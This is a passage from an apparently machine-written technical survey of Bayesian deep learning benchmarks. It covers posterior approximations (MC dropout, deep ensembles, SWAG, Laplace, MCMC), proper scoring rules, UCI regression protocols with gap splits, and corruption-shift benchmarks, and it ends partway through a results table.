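# Benchmarks of Bayesian deep learning and uncertainty baselines: what has been measured

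## What is compared and how predictions are scored

Bayesian deep learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make neural networks estimate how uncertain their predictions are. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or the measurements of a building, into an output through layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, and training on examples sets their values. Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, while the Bayesian approach keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions of many plausible networks. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates the aim with a network that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Its error band should stay narrow in that range and widen outside it, where the network had no data.

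There are several methods for Bayesian deep learning, all of them approximate. Since about 2015, researchers have regularly published benchmarks, experiments that train competing methods on the same data and score their predictions. These usually include baselines, which are simple methods, such as one ordinary network, that anything more elaborate ought to beat. Researchers disagree about whether the usual scores, which examine one prediction at a time, capture the uncertainty that a decision needs. They also disagree about how much of a published ranking comes from unequal tuning or luck. Both disputes depend on what the methods compute and what the scores measure.

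### The posterior and the predictive distribution

The recipe begins with a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that the modeller fixes before looking at any data. It is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the total probability is one:

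p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the training data. To predict the label y of a new input x, one takes the forecast of every possible setting of the weights and counts each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Benchmarks score a model's predictive distribution, or an approximation to it. This distribution consists of the probabilities the model gives to the possible outcomes for an input, after averaging over its uncertainty about its weights. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) liken this averaging to using an ensemble of infinitely many networks.

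Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. It has a closed form for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but not for a network whose weights pass through many layers of non-linear functions. Approximating it on a grid is also infeasible, because ten values per weight would require 10^1000 evaluations for a network with only a thousand weights. The rescaling constant p(D) is an integral over the same space, and Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, name it as the key difficulty.

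So the methods settle for a sample. They produce S settings of the weights and average the forecasts:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, wₛ)

The newest work on sampling uses the same average, for instance *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026). Methods differ mostly in where the weight settings come from.

A benchmark score does not distinguish a sample that represents the posterior badly from a posterior that is itself a poor guide. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, stress that the posterior may be a poor guide when the modeller chooses a convenient prior that does not suit the problem. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, warn that a strong benchmark result does not imply that an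 algorithm came anywhere near the true Bayesian average.

### Where each method gets its networks

The simplest baseline is a single network trained in the ordinary way, by searching for the weights w that maximise log p(D | w) + log p(w), where D is the training data. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is the weight decay penalty, so training with weight decay already searches for the peak of the posterior. Predictions then use only that one setting of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe this as Bayesian averaging with all the probability on a single point. This does little harm if the posterior is narrow, but they argue that modern networks have broad posteriors because the data leave many quite different settings of the weights about equally good.

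Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but MC dropout keeps it on. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) ran the same input through the network many times, with a new random subset switched off on each pass, and averaged the outputs. Each pass uses a different network, because random columns of the weight matrices are set to zero. Training is unchanged, and the passes can run in parallel. In regression, where the output is a number, the predicted variance is the variance among the passes plus a constant for noise, whose value depends on the dropout rate, the weight decay, the amount of data and a length-scale in the prior.

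To build a deep ensemble, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks (they recommend five) from different random starting weights, each on the full training set in a different shuffled order, and average the predicted probabilities. They also tried giving each network its own resampled version of the data, as is standard for ensembles of decision trees, but performance got worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and neural networks generally perform better with more data. For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and they approximate the resulting mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

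Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, is a form of variational inference: pick a simple family of distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior. The family gives every weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each training step draws random noise ε, sets w = μ + σε, and adjusts μ and σ by the usual gradient method so as to reduce

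KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E[log p(D | w)]

where q is the fitted distribution, the expectation runs over weights drawn from q, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The first term charges for straying from the prior and the second for fitting the data badly. This sum differs from the divergence between q and the true posterior only by log p(D), which does not depend on q, so the intractable constant drops out of the search. The cost is two numbers per weight instead of one, plus a real restriction: independent Gaussians cannot represent weights that have to move together.

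SWAG, introduced by Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, updates the weights on small random batches of data. SWAG starts from a trained network, continues SGD at a high constant learning rate, and records the weights along the way. Their average is the centre of the Gaussian. Half of the covariance comes from the variance of each weight taken separately, and half from the last few recorded deviations from the running average, which carry some information about which weights move together. To make a prediction, SWAG samples sets of weights from the Gaussian and averages their predictions as before.

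The Laplace approximation also ends in a Gaussian but takes its width from curvature. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) revived this old method for deep learning in *Laplace Redux*. At the trained weights the slope of the training loss is zero, so to second order the loss is quadratic, and the exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian. The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights, and its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the weights are less uncertain in directions where the loss rises steeply. All of this happens after training, so the method works on a network that someone else trained. The number of entries in the full Hessian is the square of the number of weights, so practical versions keep only parts of it or treat just the last layer as uncertain. With the usual Hessian approximations, plain averaging of predictions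 over sampled weights can do poorly, and Daxberger and colleagues point to a version that replaces the network with its linear approximation. "Laplace" in a results table can therefore refer to several different methods.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) assumes no shape for the posterior. It moves through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, using only the product p(D | w) p(w) and its gradient. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does this by simulating a particle that slides over the density surface in many small steps. An accept-or-reject test at the end, the Metropolis–Hastings correction, removes the error that the finite steps introduce. Every step needs a gradient over the full training set. Izmailov and colleagues used up to 100,000 steps per iteration, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips, and did not present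 this as a practical method. The steps have to be small because larger ones lower the chance of acceptance. On an image classifier, the average acceptance probability was 72.2% at a step size of 0.00001 and 12.5% at 0.0005.

Stochastic-gradient MCMC replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a small batch. In 2011 Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, showed that adding the right amount of noise to SGD turns its iterates into posterior samples as the step size shrinks. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2014) extended the idea to HMC. *Revisiting the Effects of Stochasticity for Hamiltonian Samplers* (2021) explains that HMC then needs an extra friction term to counteract the batch noise. Izmailov and colleagues object that such samplers are biased, because they skip the accept-or-reject test and because the batch noise shifts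 the distribution the chain converges to. Sommer and Rügamer reply that with a small step size this bias usually causes less error than bad starting points and too few samples. They also report that recent samplers, given good starting weights, take about as long as the initial training, while older ones took 10 or 100 times as long.

The costs differ enough to matter when comparing scores. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, express them in units of one ordinary network, with M for the number of ensemble members and S for the number of sampled weight settings or passes:

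| Method | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout | 1 | S |
| Deep ensemble | M | M |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2 | S |
| SWAG | 1 | S |
| Laplace, last layer only | 1, then a step after training | 1, plus the Hessian |
| MCMC | high | S |

They recommend comparing methods at equal compute where possible, since ensembles buy much of their apparent advantage with M training runs.

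### Which methods are Bayesian

Of these methods, HMC, its stochastic-gradient relatives, Bayes by Backprop and the Laplace approximation are Bayesian by construction. Each starts from a prior and a posterior and makes an identifiable approximation. The other methods were given a Bayesian interpretation later, or at least need an argument to justify one.

Dropout was introduced as a regularisation method. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout before every weight layer is equivalent to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. The approximating family consists of distributions over weight matrices with random columns set to zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, and a dropout rate that is not tuned on the data does not. They found it more plausible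 to interpret dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

SWAG is motivated by a theory that the path of SGD reflects the shape of the posterior. Maddox and colleagues tested the theory's assumptions and found that they fail for deep networks, so they relied on measurements instead. They found that near a trained solution, in the few directions that SGD explores, the posterior looks roughly Gaussian and SWAG fits it well.

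The main dispute is over deep ensembles, which were introduced as a non-Bayesian alternative. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is right and averages only because the data cannot yet identify it. Ensembles combine models, so on this view they can improve predictions even when no single member is right. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and fit the same data, so with more data the ensemble narrows to one hypothesis, as a posterior does. They also argue that the aim is to compute the integral that averages predictions over the posterior, and that faithful posterior samples are only one way to do this. Sampling a second weight setting that computes the same function as the first adds nothing to the estimate. Networks trained from different random starts tend to land in separate regions of good weights, so a few of them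 may cover more of the integral than many samples from one region.

Sommer and Rügamer, by contrast, grant that deep ensembles are a strong baseline but accept them as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Daxberger and colleagues argue that ensembles, MC dropout and SWAG each have at least one drawback, which may be heavy computation, weaker performance or an unsatisfying Bayesian interpretation. Held-out scores cannot show how well a method approximates the posterior, because they depend only on the predicted probabilities. Measuring this requires a trustworthy reference for the posterior.

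### Noise in the data and ignorance about the model

A forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. For example, the odds of a fair coin stay at 50:50 no matter how many flips we record. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the model, which more data can reduce. In Bayesian terms, epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the posterior.

An ordinary classifier's output probabilities can express noise but not uncertainty about the weights, because it has only one set of weights. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate the consequence with a point far from the training data, where the network's function happens to be large. Converting that output to a probability gives a value near 1, so a guess looks almost certain. Averaging over many plausible functions lowers the probability.

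An ensemble of networks can separate uncertainty into noise and ignorance. In regression, the total variance at an input is the average of the networks' own variances (noise) plus the variance of their means (ignorance). If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the total is 1 + 4 = 5. Both parts are needed. In a toy problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that a learned variance was a better guide to uncertainty than the spread among networks trained only to predict a mean, and that ensembling improved the estimates further, especially away from the training data.

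Classification does the same with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If two networks each give probability 0.5 to both of two possible labels, their averaged forecast has entropy 0.69, all of it noise. If instead one network gives 0.9 to the first label and the other gives it 0.1, the averaged forecast and its entropy are unchanged, but each network's own forecast has an entropy of only 0.33. The difference, 0.37, counts as epistemic.

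Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data. For example, if a model predicts recovery from illness using age alone, variation due to blood pressure counts as noise until blood pressure becomes an input.

### Scores for classifiers

The most common score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, averaged over the test cases. Lower is better. Some papers flip the sign and report a log predictive density, where higher is better. NLL depends only on the probability given to the true outcome and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so one confident miss can outweigh many good forecasts.

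For a method that averages the predictions of several networks, the NLL is computed from the averaged probabilities. If two members give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their NLLs average 1.20, while the combined forecast of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69. The combined forecast's NLL is never higher than the average of its members' NLLs, although it can be higher than the best member's.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, averaged over the labels and the test cases. The outcome is coded as 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. The score measures much the same qualities as NLL, but it has an upper limit, so it penalizes extreme misses less. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide by the number of labels, while others only sum over them, which doubles the score for a two-label problem and makes scores from different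 papers easy to misread.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how closely stated confidences match observed accuracy. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the top label, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, gives its top choice a probability of 0.8 on each of ten cases, and is right on eight. Its NLL is (8 × 0.223 + 2 × 1.609) / 10 = 0.50, and its ECE is 0. If a second classifier is right on the same eight cases but gives its top choice 0.99 each time, each hit adds only 0.01 to the sum, each miss adds 4.6, and the NLL rises to 0.93. The ECE rises to 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19. A third classifier, also right on eight, gives its top choice 1.0 on five cases and is right on all of them, then gives 0.6 on the other five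 and is right on three. Its ECE is 0, the same as the first classifier's, but its NLL is lower, at 0.34.

| Forecasts on ten cases, eight correct | NLL | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every case | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.99 on every case | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 on five cases, 0.6 on five | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0 |

All three rows have the same accuracy. ECE is higher for the overconfident classifier but does not distinguish the first classifier from the third, even though the third is more useful because its confidence shows which cases are doubtful. NLL and the Brier score reflect both differences.

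The reason is that they are proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For example, if the first label occurs 80% of the time and the forecaster gives it probability r, the expected NLL is −0.8 log r − 0.2 log(1 − r). Its slope is zero where 0.8/r = 0.2/(1 − r), which gives r = 0.8, and any other report gives a higher expected NLL.

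ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a useless classifier can score well on it. If two labels are equally common, a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the first label a probability just over 0.5 has an ECE of almost zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions with confidence 0.9, of which three are correct, and five with confidence 0.7, all of which are correct. With one wide bin, ECE is 0 because average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8. With ten narrow bins, it is 0.30. Differences in ECE between methods can also come from temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits (its raw outputs) by one number fitted on held-out data. This can correct much of a classifier's miscalibration, so a gap in ECE may exist only because one method used it and the other did not.

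### Scores for regression

When the outcome is a number, the forecast is a density, often a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Up to a constant, its NLL for an outcome y is

(log σ²) / 2 + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalizes wide forecasts. The second penalizes errors relative to the predicted width and grows with the square of the error. Because a density depends on the unit of measurement, NLL can be negative, and converting lengths from metres to centimetres adds 4.6 to it. Regression NLLs are therefore comparable only on the same dataset with the same scaling. NLL also depends on how a paper combines its networks' predictions. Gal and Ghahramani score the full mixture over dropout passes, whereas Lakshminarayanan and colleagues approximate their ensemble with a single Gaussian, and the same networks can score differently under the two methods.

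The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is gentler. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution (the probability of an outcome at or below each value) with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value, and integrates the squared difference. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the outcome. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, CRPS equals the absolute error.

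NLL penalises a single overconfident miss much more heavily than CRPS does. If an outcome lies one unit from the mean of a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation 1, the full NLL is 1.42 and the CRPS is 0.60. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 instead, NLL rises to 48.6, while CRPS rises only to 0.94. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* that both scores are strictly proper, so both favour the true distribution on average. On a small test set, however, the difference in how they penalise overconfident misses can decide a ranking.

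Prediction intervals are scored by coverage and width. Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the intervals, so 90% intervals should cover about 90% of outcomes. Width is the average length of the intervals. Intervals can have the right coverage without being informative. For example, someone forecasting house prices could give every house the range that holds the middle 90% of past prices and reach about 90% coverage without using any information about the individual houses. Measuring width would show that these intervals are wide. But judging by width alone would favor intervals that are too short, so the two measures need to be read together.

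Recent comparisons include conformal prediction, which is designed to achieve coverage directly. It sets the length of its intervals from a model's errors on held-out data, which guarantees coverage on average as long as the held-out and test data come from the same distribution. It gives no density, so Zhan and colleagues fit a Gaussian to each interval to compute CRPS and NLL, and they warn that both figures are approximations.

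### One label at a time

Every score above compares the forecast for one input with its outcome, then averages over the test set. These scores evaluate marginal predictions, which are predictive distributions for the label of a single input. A joint prediction is a predictive distribution for the labels of several inputs together, including how they depend on each other. The number of labels predicted together is the order, τ, so a marginal prediction has order 1. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) observed that work on Bayesian deep learning had largely been limited to order 1. They argued that good decisions depend on joint predictions, and built a benchmark that also scores order 10.

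## Held-out scores on small regression tables

Much of the order-1 evidence for regression comes from one benchmark, which consists of ten public tables, a small network and two scores on held-out rows. *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) introduced it to test a new method. Other groups then reused the protocol and often copied the published scores too.

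### The 2015 protocol

The tables come from the UCI repository, a public archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. Each row lists a few inputs that describe one case, such as a building design or a yacht hull, and one number to predict, such as the heat the building needs or the drag on the hull.

| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | Test rows per split (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 6 | 31 |
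| Boston | 506 | 13 | 51 |
| Energy | 768 | 8 | 77 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | 103 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 11 | 160 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 8 | 819 |
| Power | 9,568 | 4 | 957 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 16 | 1,193 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 9 | 4,573 |
| Year | 515,345 | 90 | 51,535 |

Hernández-Lobato and Adams trained on a random 90% of the rows and tested on the rest. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the scores, except on Protein (five splits) and Year (one). Each network had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for Protein and Year, and trained for 40 epochs (passes over the data). They reported the root mean squared error (RMSE), which depends only on the predicted mean, and the test log-likelihood, which is the NLL with its sign reversed.

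Their method, probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), gives every weight its own Gaussian, as Bayes by Backprop does, but fits it without sampling. The forward pass carries means and variances through the layers, approximating each layer's output with Gaussians. It ends with Z, the probability density that the network gives to the observed outcome. The backward pass then updates the mean m and variance v of each weight:

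m ← m + v (∂ log Z / ∂m)

v ← v − v² [(∂ log Z / ∂m)² − 2 (∂ log Z / ∂v)]

The variance acts as a learning rate, so a weight that the data have already pinned down moves less.

PBP had the lowest RMSE on six of the ten tables, compared with an older form of variational inference and ordinary backpropagation. Both of those methods needed a search over 30 settings per split. PBP needed no search, and took 13 seconds on Boston compared with 677 seconds for ordinary backpropagation. Hernández-Lobato and Adams reported log-likelihoods only for the two Bayesian methods, so the original table has no uncertainty score for an ordinary network.

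### Three methods and two rankings

Gal and Ghahramani reused the protocol for MC dropout, with dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.005 because the networks were small. They chose the noise level by log-likelihood on validation data, then trained the final networks for ten times as many epochs as PBP, since dropout converges more slowly. The total time was still similar, at 276 seconds per split on Naval, including the noise-level search, against 220 for PBP. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks for 40 epochs and took the scores for PBP and MC dropout from the original papers.

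| Dataset | RMSE, PBP | RMSE, MC dropout | RMSE, deep ensemble | NLL, PBP | NLL, MC dropout | NLL, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.01 | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| Energy | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.38 |
| Protein | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Yacht | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.18 |

The deep ensemble has the best NLL on all four tables and the worst RMSE on three of them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to training on NLL instead of squared error. On Energy, the ordinary network that Hernández-Lobato and Adams tuned in 2015 had an RMSE of 1.10, lower than any of the three methods.

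The published error bars make these comparisons harder to interpret. Gal and Ghahramani first gave dropout's RMSE on Boston as 2.97 ± 0.85, then corrected the error bar to 0.19, explaining that they had scaled it up by a factor of 4.5. That factor is almost exactly √20, the ratio of the standard deviation across 20 splits to the standard error of their mean. The ensemble paper's table contains the uncorrected figures. Its own error bars are about as wide (± 1.00 on Boston), while the PBP column next to them has standard errors (± 0.18). On Concrete, the table prints the ensemble's RMSE of 6.03 in bold, the usual mark of a best result, but not PBP's lower 5.67.

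### How much of the log-likelihood is the noise level

Suppose a forecaster gives every test row the same Gaussian error bar, with a standard deviation equal to the RMSE. The average NLL is then

½ log(2π) + log(RMSE) + ½ = 1.42 + log(RMSE)

and no other constant width scores better. PBP's RMSE on Protein is 4.73, for which the formula gives 2.97, exactly the NLL that PBP obtained. The formula also comes within 0.01 of PBP's NLL on Concrete, Kin8nm, Power, Wine and Year. On these six tables PBP's log-likelihood is in effect its RMSE on another scale, and gives no sign that PBP could tell doubtful predictions from safe ones.

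Differences in RMSE also complicate comparisons between methods. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) points out that dropout matched or beat its rivals' log-likelihood on all ten tables but also had a lower RMSE on nine, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. On Protein, by the formula, dropout's lower RMSE alone should improve its NLL by log(4.73/4.36) = 0.08, which is its whole lead over PBP.

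Deep ensembles had an RMSE of 2.09 on Energy, which would give an NLL of 2.16 with a constant error bar, but they scored 1.38. Most of this gain comes from the noise model. PBP and dropout fit one noise level for the whole table, whereas each ensemble member predicts a separate variance for each input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also scored a single network of this kind, which has no uncertainty about its weights. Its NLL on Energy was 1.61, much better than that of PBP or dropout. An ensemble of five networks without a learned variance had an RMSE of 1.61, better than the deep ensemble's, but a much worse NLL of 9.54, because its predicted variance came only from the spread among its members. On Year, such an ensemble's 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes.

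*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) shows with several examples that test log-likelihood can also rank approximations to the posterior in the wrong order. On the five smallest UCI tables, a richer approximation in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks* (2020) nearly always achieved a better variational bound, which suggests a closer fit to the posterior, but occasionally a slightly worse test log-likelihood. The paper attributes the worse log-likelihoods to the model itself being wrong for the data.

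### Gap splits

Random splits scatter the test rows among the training rows, so they rarely test a method in regions where it has no training data. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, suspected that this made mean-field variational inference, the independent-Gaussian approximation that Bayes by Backprop uses, look better than it is. Mean-field inference scored well on the UCI tables but badly on sequential decision tasks that need good uncertainty estimates.

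They therefore built "gap" splits, one for each input. They sorted the rows by that input, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the two outer thirds. A good method should fit the random splits well and avoid failing badly on the gap splits. The gap splits made little difference on seven of the nine tables, the exceptions being Naval and Energy. On Wine, for instance, mean-field inference had an NLL of 0.96 on both kinds of split.

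| Method, hidden layers | Naval, random | Naval, gap | Energy, random | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foong and colleagues* | | | | |
| Single network, 1 | −5.75 | 885.51 | 1.02 | 67.81 |
| Mean-field inference, 1 | −6.04 | 1,961.52 | 0.75 | 42.43 |
| Linearised Laplace, 1 | −6.40 | 15.66 | 0.82 | 6.49 |
| *Ober and Rasmussen* | | | | |
| Single network, 1 | −5.19 | 12.06 | 0.87 | 4.06 |
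| Mean-field inference, 1 | −5.91 | 1,318.01 | 0.74 | 83.48 |
| MC dropout, 1 | −3.31 | −2.46 | 1.89 | 20.71 |
| Neural linear, regularised, 2 | −8.58 | 12,294.53 | 0.69 | 95.79 |
| Neural linear, Bayesian noise, 2 | −7.96 | 2.29 | 0.54 | 3.87 |

All the figures are NLLs. A value of 1,962 corresponds to misses of around 63 predicted standard deviations.

Foong and colleagues traced the failure of mean-field inference to the independence of its weights. Take a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, whose outputs are φ(a) = max(a, 0). If the first-layer weights are fixed and the output weights Wᵢ and bias b are independent, the variance of the prediction at x is

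Var[y(x)] = Σ Var[Wᵢ] φ(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

where aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i, a linear function of x. Each squared term is convex, so the sum is convex too, and the variance between two clusters of data can never exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters. A sensible posterior would behave differently. Many functions pass through both clusters and bend at different places in between, but shifting a bend without spoiling the fit requires several weights to change together. In a one-dimensional example, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same kind of network did show wider error bars in the gap, so the approximation was at fault and not the network.

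*Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (Ober and Rasmussen, 2019) used the same splits to test a method that takes less compute. The neural linear model uses every layer but the last to compute features φ(x), then does exact Bayesian linear regression on them. Its predictive variance is σ² + φ(x)ᵀVφ(x), where σ² is the noise variance and V is the posterior covariance of the last layer's weights. The paper compared several ways of learning the features. The regularised version maximises the marginal likelihood (the probability of the training data after averaging over the last layer's weights) with a penalty on large weights. The "Bayesian noise" version also puts a prior on σ² and averages over it.

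On random splits, the regularised two-layer model ranked third of ten, and its Naval score was close to the best. On the gap splits it ranked last, with an average NLL of 12,295 on Naval and a standard error of 7,478. Its mean predictions there were still better than those of mean-field inference, with an RMSE of 0.01 against 0.03. Maximising the marginal likelihood tends to push the fitted noise variance σ² towards zero, and when σ² is tiny, even a small prediction error produces a very large NLL. The Bayesian noise models avoided such extreme NLLs.

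Gap scores also need to be read with care. Ober and Rasmussen got their splits from Foong, yet their ordinary one-layer network scored 12 on Naval and Foong's scored 886. The two studies chose training settings differently, and Ober and Rasmussen found that tuning also changed most of their own results. MC dropout did well in the Naval gap, but it had fitted the random splits poorly, and wide error bars everywhere reduce the penalty for bad predictions in a gap. A model has no reason to become less certain when the missing range belongs to an irrelevant input, so *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression* (2020) makes gaps only in inputs that correlate strongly with the outcome, such as the number of rooms in Boston homes.

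### Few inputs, tiny networks, small test sets

Most later studies drop Year, the only table with more than 16 inputs, because tuning on it takes so long. In the one-layer version of the benchmark, the networks for the remaining tables have about 300 to 1,100 weights. At this scale neural networks have no clear advantage. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) lists scores for a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that puts probabilities directly on functions. The Gaussian process has a better NLL than PBP, MC dropout and deep ensembles on seven of nine tables, including Boston (2.22) and Wine (0.67, against 0.93 for the best of the three). The runs come from separate papers, so small differences mean little, but the 0.26 gap on Wine is not small.

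*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a doctoral thesis, argues that relying on UCI datasets means testing Bayesian deep learning where it is least suitable. Rankings on these tables have also disagreed with those from a medical imaging benchmark. The thesis still advises against giving up regression. A classifier's mistake has a bounded loss if all errors count equally, whereas a predicted number can be wrong by any amount. It also argues that most recent work relies too heavily on image classification.

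The small test sets also make the averages unstable. Dropout's mean RMSE on Boston was 2.97, but its median was 2.68, and the middle half of the 20 splits ranged from 2.45 to 3.35. Its lead over PBP was 0.04. The splits reuse the same 506 rows, so they are not 20 independent experiments. Researchers have since measured this noise by repeatedly subsampling such tables. *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) reports the best results on six of nine tables but cautions that scores vary widely on the smallest ones and can be sensitive to hyperparameters.

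The tables are more useful for identifying methods that fit badly. Foong and colleagues ran the Laplace approximation with and without linearising the network, and the NLL on Yacht was 1.01 with linearisation and 3.75 without it. That difference is too large for noise between splits to plausibly explain.

### Use in 2026

New methods are still tested on these tables, usually with a changed protocol. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) keeps the 20 random 90/10 splits but uses two hidden layers and input-dependent noise, and plots each method's average NLL rank against the amount of computation it needs. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps the single layer of 50 units, splits the rows 80/20 and adds 95% prediction intervals. *Denoising Implicit Variational Inference* (2026) uses six of the tables.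 Some papers use them as a preliminary check. *Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026) tests on nine before turning to turbulence, its main subject, and limits its networks to the parameter count of the Bayesian network it compares them with.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compares uncertainty over all of a network's weights with uncertainty over the last layer alone, and finds no benefit from the full version on UCI regression. Ober and Rasmussen had suggested something similar in 2019, when they found that exact inference over one layer often beat approximate inference over the whole network.

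Scores from different papers are seldom comparable because the protocols differ, but authors still copy them. Six of the seven log-likelihoods that *BALI* (2024) lists for PBP match the 2015 figures to the third decimal. The 2015 networks were trained for 40 epochs. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) had already shown, by re-running MC dropout in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, that a baseline stopped so early can look much weaker than it is.

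## Held-out scores on image and text classification, with and without distribution shift

Image and text benchmarks have thousands of test cases, so their average scores vary less than those on the small UCI tables. Researchers can also change the test data in measured steps to create distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the training data. This matters because a classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy on familiar images may be badly overconfident on blurred ones.

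### Graded corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of methods under distribution shift. They trained each method on ordinary data, then scored it on data that differed more and more from the training data.

| Dataset | Task | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | Rotating or sliding the digits |
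| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | ResNet-20 | 16 corruptions, 5 strengths each |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | The same corruptions |
| 20 Newsgroups | Topic of a message, 10 classes | LSTM, a network that reads word by word | Messages on 10 other topics |
| Criteo | Whether a user clicks an advertisement | Three hidden layers | Replacing categories with random ones |

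ResNets are a standard type of image network, and the number in the name is the number of layers. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Corrupting an image this way does not change its correct label, so NLL, Brier score and ECE can all be computed. The newsgroup messages on other topics have no correct answer among the ten classes, so Ovadia and colleagues could only check whether confidence fell on them.

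They compared a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, MC dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and mean-field variational inference (as in Bayes by Backprop). They also tested two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The table gives the median score over all shifted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet ECE | Criteo NLL | Criteo ECE |
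|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.102 | 0.788 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.072 | 0.829 | 0.113 |
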